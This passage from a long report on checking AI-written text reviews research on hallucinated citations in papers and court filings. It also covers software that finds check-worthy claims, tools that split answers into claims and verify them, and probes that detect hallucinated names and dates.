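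The risk also varied widely within this single claim type. Across all the models, 28.8% of references in computational linguistics were invalid, compared with 80.2% in digital libraries. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the better models overall, invented 97.2% of its references in digital libraries. The rate of invalid references rose with publication year, from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.8% for those dated 2025. Many papers from 2025 appeared too late to be in the models' training data. When requests were repeated, famous papers came up often, while most invented references appeared only once or twice. These results fit the view that models make more errors about rarer facts.

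### References in published papers

Xu and colleagues then ran the same program on 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers published at eight AI and computer security conferences from 2020 to 2025. It flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid. They could not trace 603 of the invalid references, and the other 136 had wrong details, such as a garbled title.

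That is about one reference in 3,000, hundreds of times lower than the rate for even the best model. The likely reason is that few references in published papers come from a model's memory. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 73% of researchers said they mainly took reference details from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. An editor assessing a citation's risk should therefore ask how the writer found it, since error rates differ greatly between citations from a database and citations recalled by a model, even though both are the same claim type.

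AI can't be responsible for all 739, because the problem predates it. Between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had an invalid reference in each year from 2020 to 2024. One wrong title for the AugMix paper appeared in 16 papers, possibly because the review website OpenReview supplied it to anyone who clicked the site's citation button.

The share of papers with an invalid reference rose from an earlier average of 0.89% to 1.61% in 2025. At the earlier rate, about 105 fewer papers would have had one that year. AI writing tools are a plausible cause of the increase, but Xu and colleagues could not establish who or what wrote any particular reference.

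### Court filings

Courts provide a second record of invented citations. The French lawyer and researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. The database had 2,334 cases in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US cases in October. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of those, and lawyers were involved in 587.

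Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* labels the false material in each case as fabricated, falsely quoted or misrepresented. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers filed a brief with at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. For this case, the database lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law.

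The published breakdowns are partial and predate 2026. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* examined 342 US cases up to October 2025 and found that 91% involved invented cases or citations. Social Science Space reported that fabricated citations were the most common error in the worldwide record up to mid-December 2025, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. One case can have several labels, so other types of error could also be common among Burton's cases.

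Robert reports that the number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Cases reach the database late, so the recent figures will probably rise, and the fall may be less steep than it looks. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 cases belonged to the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions came from earlier quarters.

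Errors may also be getting harder to notice. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes mistakes ranging from fake cases to arguments that subtly hurt the client. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that put the hallucination rate of leading specialised legal research tools at 17% to 33%, even though those tools retrieve real documents.

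Recent cases show that a misstatement can remain after an attempt to correct it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist, although the court decisions were real. The lawyer deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the courts had decided, and had to pay $2,500. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another lawyer who knew that a clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft, asked Claude to fix the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented the earlier rulings.

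Checking a legal citation therefore involves at least three questions: whether the case exists, whether it contains the quoted words, and whether the court decided what the brief claims. Each takes more work than the one before. An editor who treated them as a single check and looked up only the case name would have approved both briefs.

### How much harm the errors do

Penalty amounts don't separate the claim types well by severity. Vaquill found a dollar figure for 158 of the US cases involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. The largest, about $110,000, was in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the court found that lawyers had deleted fake cases but kept the legal claims based on them. Some of these figures include the other side's legal fees, which depend on how much work the error caused.

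Courts also punish lawyers for how they behave afterwards. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a US appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. Invented cases don't always bring the harshest response. In two entries Charlotin dates to the same day in November 2025, a Texas court gave a warning over a filing with an invented case, a false quotation and a misrepresented case, while a New York court publicly censured a lawyer over three misrepresented cases and no invented ones.

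The most serious false claim about a person in this section is Google's alleged description of Ashley MacIsaac as a convicted sex offender. MacIsaac ended the lawsuit, so there is no court award to indicate the extent of the harm. Naming Scholz as chancellor a few weeks after he left office is also a false claim about a person's status, but it is hard to see whom it would harm. Editors accounting for severity should therefore separate accusations of crime or misconduct from ordinary job titles.

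Small timing errors can also be unfair to people or institutions. ChatGPT told the BBC that police had reopened a murder investigation after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent 38 years in prison. According to the article it cited, police had reopened the investigation while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who rated the answer called this unfair to the police and expected it to lead to a complaint.

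False quotations can embarrass the publisher as well as the person misquoted. Willison (2026) reproduces a correction from *The New York Times*, which had printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation from him. Willison also quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that companies should be as liable for AI summaries as for summaries by human writers. If courts agreed, publishers would have more reason to check claims about named people, whatever the error rate.

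### Why some errors are easier to catch

These records include only errors that somebody looked for, recognised and could prove. An invented court case is unusually easy to catch because the opposing lawyer, who is paid to find weaknesses, searches for the case and finds nothing. A slightly wrong number is harder to catch because the lawyer has to suspect it and then find the right one.

This can completely change the apparent order of claim types. Here is an invented set of 1,000 errors:

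| Error | Actual errors | Chance of entering the record | Recorded errors | Actual share | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 100 | 60% | 60 | 10% | 63% |
| Misstated ruling | 300 | 10% | 30 | 30% | 31% |
| Wrong number or date | 600 | 1% | 6 | 60% | 6% |

In the recorded counts, the rarest type of error looks like the most common. Dividing each type's count by the chance that an error of that type gets recorded would give the true counts, but nobody knows those chances for real court filings. Nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake either, so the database can't provide an error rate.

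Even invented references can go unnoticed when nobody has a reason to check them. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Researchers found the 603 untraceable references by building a program to look for them. The program compared only titles, so it could not have detected cases where an author misrepresented a real paper.

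However, citations are also worth checking because invented ones are easy to prove. The court record may exaggerate how common invented cases are, but it can still be a good reason for editors to make citations a high priority. It is a poor reason to leave numbers until last.

### How the order compares with controlled tests

Invented citations are the most common error in the court record, and models also produced them at high rates in GhostCite's tests. Those tests avoided the bias towards errors that people notice, because a program looked up every reference. Kalai and Vempala's argument about rare facts had given less reason to expect invented citations.

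The evidence on numbers and dates is harder to reconcile. GPT-4o got dates wrong about twice as often as quantities in FactNet, but those quantities were stable measurements such as heights. The audit's worst number question concerned a death toll that had changed over time. Neither the audit nor the court database gives a separate error rate for dates or numbers, so they can't confirm or overturn FactNet's ranking of the two. The sources may agree on places, since "Where is Elon Musk from?" produced fewer significant issues than any other shared question except the one about World Cup hosts.

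Search removes fewer errors than the short-answer tests suggested. All four assistants in the audit made serious accuracy errors in about a fifth of their answers. This is probably partly because a news answer contains many claims. SimpleQA's questions also have fixed answers, while a news search can return an outdated page.

The audit gives an error rate for quotations, which the controlled tests did not, but only per answer. Neither the audit nor the tests give a usable error rate for credentials. The reasons to check credentials carefully are that a false one could do harm and that an editor can easily look it up.

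## Sorting claims automatically

An editor can label the claims in one article by hand, but a service that publishes thousands of model-written answers a day needs software to find each claim and assign it a check. Most research on such software started with politicians' speeches and later turned to text written by models.

### Scoring sentences from presidential debates

The best-known early system is ClaimBuster, which Hassan, Arslan and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, began building in December 2014. Paid participants read sentences from US presidential debates and gave each one of three labels:

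- **Non-factual:** "But I think it's time to talk about the future."
- **Unimportant factual:** "Next Tuesday is Election day."
- **Check-worthy factual:** "He voted against the first Gulf War."

A sentence counted as check-worthy if the general public would want to know whether it was true. Of 20,617 sentences, 24% were check-worthy and 66% were non-factual. *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020) describes the public version of the dataset, which has 23,533 sentences from debates between 1960 and 2016.

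ClaimBuster uses the words, parts of speech and named entities in a sentence to estimate the probability that it is check-worthy, so fact-checkers can start with the highest scores. About 94% of the 100 debate sentences it scored highest were check-worthy. When it labeled every sentence, it found 67% of the check-worthy ones, and 72% of the sentences it flagged were check-worthy. It did worse on Twitter. People judged 39 of 1,000 political tweets check-worthy, and only 19 of those were in ClaimBuster's top 100.

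Numbers were the second most useful clue, after past-tense verbs. They appeared in 45% of check-worthy sentences and 6% of non-factual ones. A rule that flagged every sentence with a number would therefore have missed 55% of the check-worthy sentences, and at most 73% of its flags would have been correct. ClaimBuster's precision was about equal to that maximum, so its advantage was in finding claims without numbers.

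### Full Fact's seven categories

A ClaimBuster score doesn't indicate what kind of check a sentence needs. The charity Full Fact wanted software that would find checkable claims and let editors judge their importance. For *Towards Automated Factchecking* (2018), Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to sort sentences from political TV programmes into seven categories, one per sentence. The table shows each category's share of the 4,080 sentences on which most annotators agreed, and the fraction of that category's sentences that a program labelled correctly.

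| Category | Example | Share | Program's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a claim | What do you think? | 54.8% | 90% |
| Other claim | He has advocated for a junk food tax | 23.3% | 55% |
| Quantity, past or present | 1 in 4 people wait over 6 weeks for a doctor | 9.9% | 79% |
| Prediction | School funding will have fallen by 5% by 2019 | 4.4% | 27% |
| Personal experience | I can't save for a deposit | 3.0% | 39% |
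| Correlation or causation | Grammar schools don't aid social mobility | 2.6% | 13% |
| Laws or rules | EU residents can't claim a certain benefit after six months | 1.9% | 4% |

The program was much better at the simpler task of separating claims from everything else. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues counted a sentence as a claim if it involved a quantity, a prediction, causation or a law. The program found 80% of the claims, and 88% of the sentences it flagged were claims. Its F1 score was 83%, compared with 79% for the best version of ClaimBuster they trained on the same sentences. Full Fact put the program into use, which let its fact-checkers skim the highlighted claims in a transcript instead of reading all of it.

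Recall was low for laws and causation partly because the program had only 78 example sentences about laws and 107 about causation. Current language models need far fewer examples and would probably do much better.

People found the categories difficult too. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.46 for the seven categories and 0.53 for separating claims from non-claims. It reached 0.70 only when predictions and personal experience were left out and quantities were the only type counted as a claim.

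The annotators rarely confused one specific type with another. Of 1,718 disagreements, only 161 were between two of the five specific categories, such as a quantity and a law. The rest involved "other claim" or "not a claim". Causal claims were especially contentious, with 219 disagreements over whether a sentence belonged under causation or in one of those two categories.

The schema suits political television, but it has no category for names, citations or credentials, and it puts quotations under "other claim". Full Fact mostly checked statistics at the time, so it had little reason to separate these types. An editor of model-written biographies would need a different list, and the recall figures above don't show how well software would recognise a degree or a job title.

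### Why check-worthiness shifts

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left importance out of their schema partly because it changes. Claims about the EU, for example, mattered more in the UK after the 2016 referendum. Fact-checking organisations also define it differently, as Allein and Moens (2020), in *Checkworthiness in Automatic Claim Detection Models*, show:

- FactCheck.org looks for factual statements that may be wrong and asks the speaker for evidence. It does a full check only if the evidence is inadequate.
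- PolitiFact considers whether a statement is significant, possibly misleading and likely to spread. It also tries to balance its coverage of the two main US parties.
- Snopes follows what its readers search for and ask about, and avoids judging importance itself.
- Full Fact picks topics of national interest for which it has reference sources and expertise.

Fact-checking organisations use such different criteria that their choices barely overlap. In a dataset of four debates from the 2016 US election, only one of 880 sentences was selected by all nine organisations. The age of a claim also matters, as ClaimBuster's annotators marked claims by recent candidates as check-worthy more often than claims by earlier ones.

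Some training data also has a hidden bias. Researchers have treated a sentence as check-worthy if FactCheck.org published a check of it. But FactCheck.org doesn't publish a check when the speaker supplies good evidence, so claims it questioned and found well supported are labeled as not check-worthy.

Check-worthiness is also awkward for tiering because it combines the probability of an error with the harm it would do. A likely but trivial error could get the same score as an unlikely but disastrous one. An editor deciding whether a more thorough check is worth the effort has to estimate probability and harm separately. Allein and Moens doubt that check-worthiness is objective enough for software to detect.

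### Turning guidelines into prompts

Language models allow an editor to describe the criteria in words instead of collecting thousands of labelled sentences. Majer and Šnajder (2024), in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, tested this with the written guidelines that human annotators had used for five datasets. Their simplest prompt just asked whether a sentence contained a check-worthy claim. The others added a definition of the task, then explanations of the labels, then examples. Four of the datasets covered check-worthiness, and these are GPT-4 Turbo's F1 scores on them:

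| Dataset | Question only | With definition | With explanations | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimBuster debates | 80.5% | 88.5% | 88.9% | 92.7% |
| COVID-19 tweets | 46.7% | 55.2% | 58.3% | 55.6% |
| Environmental claims | 41.6% | 77.3% | 69.0% | 59.6% |
| COVID-19 news | 58.3% | 57.2% | 48.0% | 52.3% |

More detailed instructions helped steadily only on the ClaimBuster debates, and Majer and Šnajder warn that the model may have seen that dataset in training. On environmental claims, a short definition beat the full guidelines by almost 18 points. Newer models follow long instructions better, but an editor with a detailed labelling guide should still compare it with a one-paragraph version.

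CheckThat! is an annual competition for fact-checking software. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Check-Worthiness Estimation* (Hasanain, Suwaileh and colleagues, 2024) reports best F1 scores of 80.2% for English debates, 73.2% for Dutch tweets and 56.9% for Arabic tweets. The Arabic score may be low partly because the test tweets were about the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, while the training data came from earlier editions of the competition.

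The English winner was a small Llama 2 model with extra training on the competition's data. *FactFinders at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports an average recall of 84% and a precision of 80% for it. At those rates, on a test set with 88 check-worthy sentences, the model would miss about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 18 others.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition of the competition, which no longer has a check-worthiness task. One of its three tasks is to verify claims that contain quantities or dates, so the organisers now treat these types as a separate problem.

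### What people ask to have checked

Professionals' choices are not the only guide to what needs checking. Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026), in *What do people want to fact-check?*, had 457 people submit statements they were unsure about to an AI fact-checking tool. A language model sorted the 2,473 statements:

| Form of claim | Share of requests | Share in FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 72.1% | 96% |
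| Causal | 11.8% | 4% for these three together |
| Statistical | 11.5% | |
| Normative (moral or evaluative) | 4.5% | |

FEVER is a standard dataset for training and testing fact-checking programs. It contains few causal or statistical claims, so a program can do well on it with little training on either.

The requests also differ from the claims that professional fact-checkers choose to check. Full Fact's checks in 2018 were mostly statistical, but only about one request in nine was statistical. Allein and Moens describe fact-checkers as concentrating on politicians and political organisations, whereas only 18.6% of the requests were about politics or government. Half of all requests concerned natural or abstract phenomena rather than people, organisations or events.

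About a fifth of the requests (21.4%) were for statements that evidence can't settle, such as moral judgements and speculative predictions. Sorting software therefore needs a way to return a claim without a verdict. A claim's form was also a fairly good guide to the kind of check it needed. The model judged that 85% of statistical claims were directly verifiable and that 47% of causal claims needed expert interpretation or inference. Nobody checked the model's labels by hand, so these percentages are approximate. They also describe the claims people doubted, which may not be the ones that would harm them most if wrong.

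### Splitting a model's answer into claims

Debate researchers usually label whole sentences, but software has to split a model's answer into atomic claims before sorting them. FActScore splits answers into the smallest possible facts. SAFE, a later method based on FActScore, split one description of a museum on St Helena into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

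*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed to avoid such fragments. It extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. For example, it keeps "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." whole. The method ignores advice, opinions and fiction, so it found about two claims per sentence in biographies but only three per hundred sentences in short stories. In 360 comparisons with SAFE, human raters preferred VeriScore's claims 93% of the time. *VeriFastScore* (2025) uses the same definition of a claim in a faster program, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5.

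Claimify, by Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, works in three steps:

1. **Selection.** A language model discards sentences with nothing verifiable in them and trims opinions from the rest.
2. **Disambiguation.** The model looks for unclear references or grammar, as in "They will update the policy next year." If the context doesn't resolve the ambiguity, it discards the whole sentence, even if part of it is clear.
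3. **Decomposition.** The model splits what remains into claims that make sense alone, and puts any context it has inferred in brackets.

Discarding ambiguous sentences makes sense when measuring a model's accuracy, since misinterpreting them would distort the score, but it is risky for a publisher because the sentences stay in the article unchecked. An editor using Claimify should send discarded sentences to a person or have the model rewrite them.

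The method also determines which claims there are to tier. SAFE's split adds the claim that Longwood House is a place, which is almost certainly true. Enough claims like this would make descriptions look more accurate than they are. VeriScore's NVIDIA claim has the opposite problem, because it combines a founder, a date and a place. If dates and founders belong in different tiers, the software must either split the claim or give the whole claim the more demanding check.

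Splitting a sentence into claims can even change a claim's type. Metropolitansky and Larson discuss a sentence that describes Miller as the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A careless split leaves "Miller has been described as an architect", which looks like a credential. A search might then confirm it with a page about a different Miller who designs buildings.

In *WildClaims*, Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues (2025) ran two claim-extraction methods on the same 7,587 ChatGPT answers. Simply prompting a model to list the facts produced 31,108 claims, while VeriScore's method produced 90,797. Human annotators judged 40 of 100 claims from the first method to be check-worthy and 64 of 100 from VeriScore's. If those samples are representative, VeriScore's method produced almost five times as many check-worthy claims from the same text.

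Claims also turned up in creative writing, where an editor might not look for them. A user asked ChatGPT for a fake lawsuit set in Ontario, and the answer cited a Torture Act that does not exist. Under a policy that exempts creative writing from checks, editors would miss that citation.

Joko and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4.1 could pick out the check-worthy claims. These are the results for the 100 claims from VeriScore's method:

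| Prompt | Claims flagged | Check-worthy claims found, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Based on ClaimBuster's criteria | 76 | 58 |
| Based on Majer and Šnajder's | 41 | 32 |
| Flag if either prompt does | 78 | 60 |
| Flag only if both do | 39 | 30 |

Picking 78 claims at random would have found about 50 of the 64, so the combined filter found about ten more for the same number of checks. But it spared the editor only 22 checks out of 100 and missed four claims that people thought worth checking. Majer and Šnajder's prompt spared far more checks but missed half of the check-worthy claims. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, so some of these misses are debatable.

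### Claims that are hard to label

Software that recognises names and numbers is cheap and widely available, but using it to sort claims would miss those that contain neither. In the opening biography of Marta Ellingsen, it would mark her name, the university, the valley, the newspaper and the journal, along with 1998, 212, 61 and 2004. It would mark nothing in "they led the county to ban winter manure spreading", which asserts both the ban and its cause. In the debate data based on FactCheck.org's choices, Allein and Moens found that only about a third of check-worthy sentences contained a number.

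In "Marta Ellingsen, a widely admired hydrologist, earned her doctorate", the job title is easy to overlook because it is in an apposition, a phrase that renames the noun beside it. Name recognition marks "Marta Ellingsen" but not "hydrologist". A splitter that keeps details together might leave the job title inside the claim about her degree. Checking the university's register would then confirm the doctorate, and the software might accept the job title too. The safest rule is to turn every such phrase about a person into a separate claim.

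Ordinary words can also express quantities without any digits. Suppose the model had written "Most of the wells exceeded the legal limit." That sentence is false, because the survey found high nitrate in 61 of 212 wells, or 29%. "Doubled", "few" and "the largest" can cause the same problem. Full Fact's schema covers many of these cases by counting comparisons and rankings as quantities, even when no figure appears.

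"Winter manure spreading polluted the wells" is a causal claim, but a search for names and numbers would miss it because it contains neither. A search for phrases such as "because" or "led to" would also miss it, since the verb "polluted" expresses the cause. The software has to identify causation from the sentence's meaning, so it should use a language model given a clear definition of causation.

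Some claims belong to two types, like the well count inside Ellingsen's quotation. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues give the example "She said she voted to keep free school meals", which is both a quotation and a claim about a voting record. Their volunteers had to choose one category, but tiering software should allow several labels and run the check for each one.

### What a wrong label costs

If software fails to recognise a claim's type and sends it to a tier with no checks, the claim never reaches the verifier. The system's recall is therefore the labeller's recall multiplied by the verifier's. If the software recognises 80% of citations and the lookup catches 95% of the bad ones it checks, the system catches only 76% of all bad citations.

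The invented error rates, harms and costs from the decision theory section give the average loss from each mistake, if harm and cost are in the same units and false alarms are ignored.

| Type of claim left unchecked | Harm the check would have avoided | Checking cost saved | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | 95 | 1 | 94 |
| Number | 19.2 | 2 | 17.2 |
| Credential | 16.8 | 3 | 13.8 |
| Date | 9 | 1 | 8 |

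The opposite mistake, sending a description to the citation lookup, is much less serious because it wastes only one unit of effort. If the labeller is unsure, the lookup is worth running whenever the probability that the claim is a citation exceeds 1 in 95, or about 1%. When effort is limited, the threshold rises to about 10%, because the same unit of effort could avoid 9.6 units of harm if used to check numbers. At either threshold, labelling software that picks the most likely type would send too many possible citations to the lowest tier.

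The effect of mislabelling on a whole document depends on whether the editor's budget would have covered the mislabelled claims. In the earlier example, an editor with 50 units of effort checked all 10 citations and 20 of the 30 numbers, avoiding 1,334 units of harm. If the software mislabelled two citations as descriptions, the editor could use the saved effort to check one more number, but the harm avoided would fall to 1,163 units. If it mislabelled six numbers instead, the harm avoided would not change, because the editor could still find 20 numbers to check.

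If software rarely recognises a type of claim, most claims of that type miss the check meant for them. Suppose causal claims are wrong 10% of the time, a check catches half of the errors, and each error does 400 units of harm. Checking ten causal claims would avoid 200 units of harm on average. With the 2018 program's 13% recall, and the missed claims left unchecked, the system would avoid only 26.

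An editor can measure these losses with the random checks already recommended for the lowest tier, if the checker records each claim's correct type as well as whether it is true.

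## How well automatic checks work on each claim type

The number of extra errors a more intensive check catches depends on the claim type. Researchers have measured this gain in most detail for numerical claims, by giving the same kind of verifier progressively better evidence.

### Numbers

*QUANTEMP* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) collected 15,514 claims about quantities and dates that professional fact-checkers had already judged. About 58% were false, 19% were true and 23% were "conflicting" (partly right). The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to choose one of these three labels for a claim using evidence from web searches. They excluded fact-checking sites from the evidence so that the model couldn't copy a published verdict.

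They calculated F1, the combination of precision and recall, for each label:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A recall of 80% and a precision of 50% give an F1 of 62%. Weighted F1 averages the scores for the three labels, weighting each by the number of claims with that label.

The verifier's weighted F1 was 64.89% with web evidence and 69.79% with "gold" evidence, the fact-checkers' own written explanation. The table breaks this down by claim type. For the second column of scores, a language model first turned the claim into several questions and searched for each.

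| Kind of claim | Search for the claim | Search with questions | Gold evidence | Always answering "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 52.5% | 58.8% | 65.4% | 34.3% |
| Date or time | 74.3% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 63.0% |
| Range | 57.9% | 67.0% | 69.6% | 49.2% |
| Comparison | 39.7% | 53.4% | 60.4% | 16.3% |
| All | 58.5% | 64.9% | 69.8% | 41.4% |

Judging by the last column, about 74% of the date claims were false, compared with 33% of the comparisons, so a verifier could do well on dates by calling nearly everything false. Dates look easiest by raw score, but gold evidence improves on that strategy by only 18 points for dates, compared with 44 for comparisons.

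Better evidence also helped some kinds of claim more than others. Going from a simple search to gold evidence added 21 points for comparisons, 13 for statistics, 12 for ranges and 7 for dates. If each search took the same effort, an editor would probably gain more from extra searching on comparisons such as "twice as many as" than on dates such as "in 1998". The categories are approximate, since software assigned them and human reviewers agreed with its choice on 199 of the 250 claims they checked.

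Some false claims contain only real figures. One claim in the dataset was that families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794 under a Republican plan. The evidence gives an average increase of $794, but only for 8 million households earning up to about $86,000. Software that searched the evidence for $794 would find it and pass the claim.

These results come from outdated models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 51.0% on the same task, and current models would do much better.

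### Missing evidence and faulty reasoning

A verifier can fail because its search missed the relevant document or because it misjudged a document it had. More searching can fix only the first problem. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) separates the two with the dataset QuanTemp++, which pairs the claims from QuanTemp with a new collection of evidence that excludes anything published after the claim.

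| Evidence the verifier received | Weighted F1 | F1 on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 79.9% |
| Results of searching for the claim | 64.0% | 81.5% |
| Results of much better searches | 66.8% | 80.8% |
| The fact-checkers' explanation | 69.8% | 82.9% |

The better searches raised the share of relevant documents in the top ten results from 32% to 54%, but weighted F1 rose by less than three points. The queries for those searches came from the fact-checkers' published explanations, which wouldn't exist for a new claim, so an ordinary system would gain even less.

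The verifier fell 30 points short of a perfect score even when given the explanation itself, so missing evidence can't account for the gap. V, Prabhu and Anand mainly blame the models' poor understanding of ranges, thresholds and other numerical information.

The verifier in the first row had no evidence and could only go by a claim's wording, yet it spotted false claims almost as well as one that had read the explanation. Political falsehoods may have a recognisable style. But a wrong year in a model's biography of Marta Ellingsen reads exactly like the right one, so any verifier trained on these claims could do far worse on model-written text than its benchmark score suggests.

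Later work has concentrated on reasoning. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham et al., 2025) describes a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad had passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gave that figure and another gave $3,718 million, which is about the same amount. The model treated the two as different and answered "conflicting". By the paper's analysis, about 34% of QuanTemp claims have this kind of problem, where a model abandons a correct line of reasoning after misreading some of the evidence.

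Their remedy is to have the model reason about the claim several times and let a second, specially trained model choose the best attempt. This worked better than taking a majority vote among the attempts. The most efficient version first estimates whether a claim is complex enough to need the extra attempts, so it tiers effort by complexity instead of claim type. It improved performance by 18.8% over a single attempt and was 1.8 times as efficient as making several attempts at every claim.

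Replacing the small verifier with a newer small model achieved less. *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes a competition entry that scored a macro F1 of 0.57 on QuanTemp's validation claims, about level with the organisers' baseline. Macro F1 gives the three labels equal weight. In early 2026, Struß and colleagues still described numerical claims as harder for large language models to verify than other claims.

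Numbers don't seem to make claims much harder to judge when a model has no evidence. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025), in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, asked five models to judge 61,514 fact-checked claims from memory. For GPT-3.5, the only model they analysed in this detail, the presence of a number had no significant effect by itself on the error rate. Wording mattered more. GPT-4o correctly judged 79% of claims expressed as opinions and 65% of those stated as facts, and the other four models showed the same pattern. Saju and colleagues suspect that the models were judging tone and plausibility. If so, they weren't doing arithmetic, so a number wouldn't have made the task harder.

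### Names, dates and citations

Searching for every name and date in a long answer is slow. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a much cheaper detector, called a probe, that reads a model's internal activity while it writes. An entity here is a name, date, citation or similar short item. The method works like this:

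1. A model such as Llama 3.3 writes long answers to thousands of prompts, with instructions to include as many specific details as possible.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 picks out the entities, searches the web for each one, and labels it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two labels both count as hallucinated.
3. As the model processes each token (a word or part of a word), it represents the token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity.
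4. The entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and an average over the phrase would dilute the signal.

Once trained, the probe needs no searches, and it adds almost nothing to the cost of writing the answer.

The main comparison was with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. The software stops just before an entity, has the model continue the text ten times, and groups the continuations that mean the same thing. If a fraction *p* of the continuations falls into each group, then:

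> semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

If ten sampled answers all give 1998 as the year of Ellingsen's doctorate, the entropy is zero. If they split evenly among five years, it is 1.6. A model that repeats the same wrong year every time also gets zero, so this method can't catch that error.

The standard measure for comparing such detectors is AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong entity scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. These are the results for long answers by Llama-3.3-70B:

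| Method | AUC | Wrong entities caught at a 10% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% |

LoRA adds a small number of trainable weights to the model. It improves detection but can change what the model writes, unless the training penalises such changes.

Obeso and colleagues also compared entity types in answers from a smaller Llama model. Dates, people and organisations were the most common types. AUC was broadly similar for every type with at least 200 examples, so this check's accuracy gives little reason to favour names over dates. Any ranking would have to be based on error rates, harm and cost.

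Answer length made a bigger difference. On short trivia answers, the LoRA probe caught 95% of the errors at the same false alarm rate. Probes also did worse on text by larger models, perhaps because a small model doesn't contain the information needed to detect a large model's mistakes. A probe built on a small open model may therefore be poor at detecting errors in the output of a current commercial model.

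A more elaborate classifier has not helped much. In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network, which raised the share of errors caught in long answers only from 68.9% to 70.2% at a 10% false alarm rate. They also report that AUC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but that gain is doubtful because they list the same figures for accuracy, which is a different measure.

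### How many flags are right

The web-search labeller in step 2 is an automatic check, and Obeso and colleagues tested it separately. They had a model plant 904 errors in 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labeller caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the entities in unaltered text.

Whether those figures are good enough depends on how often the claims are wrong. With error rate *p*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*:

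> fraction of flags that are right = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here is what the labeller would do with 1,000 claims at three error rates:

| Error rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct claims flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 156 | 5% |
| 5% | 40 | 10 | 150 | 21% |
| 30% | 242 | 58 | 111 | 69% |

If 5% of claims were false, software that deleted every flagged claim would remove 150 true claims along with 40 false ones. If 30% were false, most of the deleted claims would be false.

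Flags from the same check can therefore deserve different treatment for different claim types. GPT-4o got 34.2% of dates and 12.8% of places wrong in FactNet. If the labeller worked equally well on both, 73% of its flags on dates would be right, but only 43% of its flags on places would be. An editor might let software rewrite flagged dates but have a person look at flagged places first.

Some false alarms come from flagging claims that are "impossible to verify". Reporting those claims separately would let an editor decide whether to look further instead of treating them as errors.

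The labeller correctly judged every planted error it checked. It missed the other 175 because it never selected them for checking, so a more powerful judge wouldn't have caught them. However, these errors were planted in text based on Wikipedia, and Obeso and colleagues expect natural errors to be harder to verify.

### Exact checks for quotations and citations

Some checks on quotations and citations require much less judgement, because a quotation or citation is partly a claim that certain words or a certain document exist.

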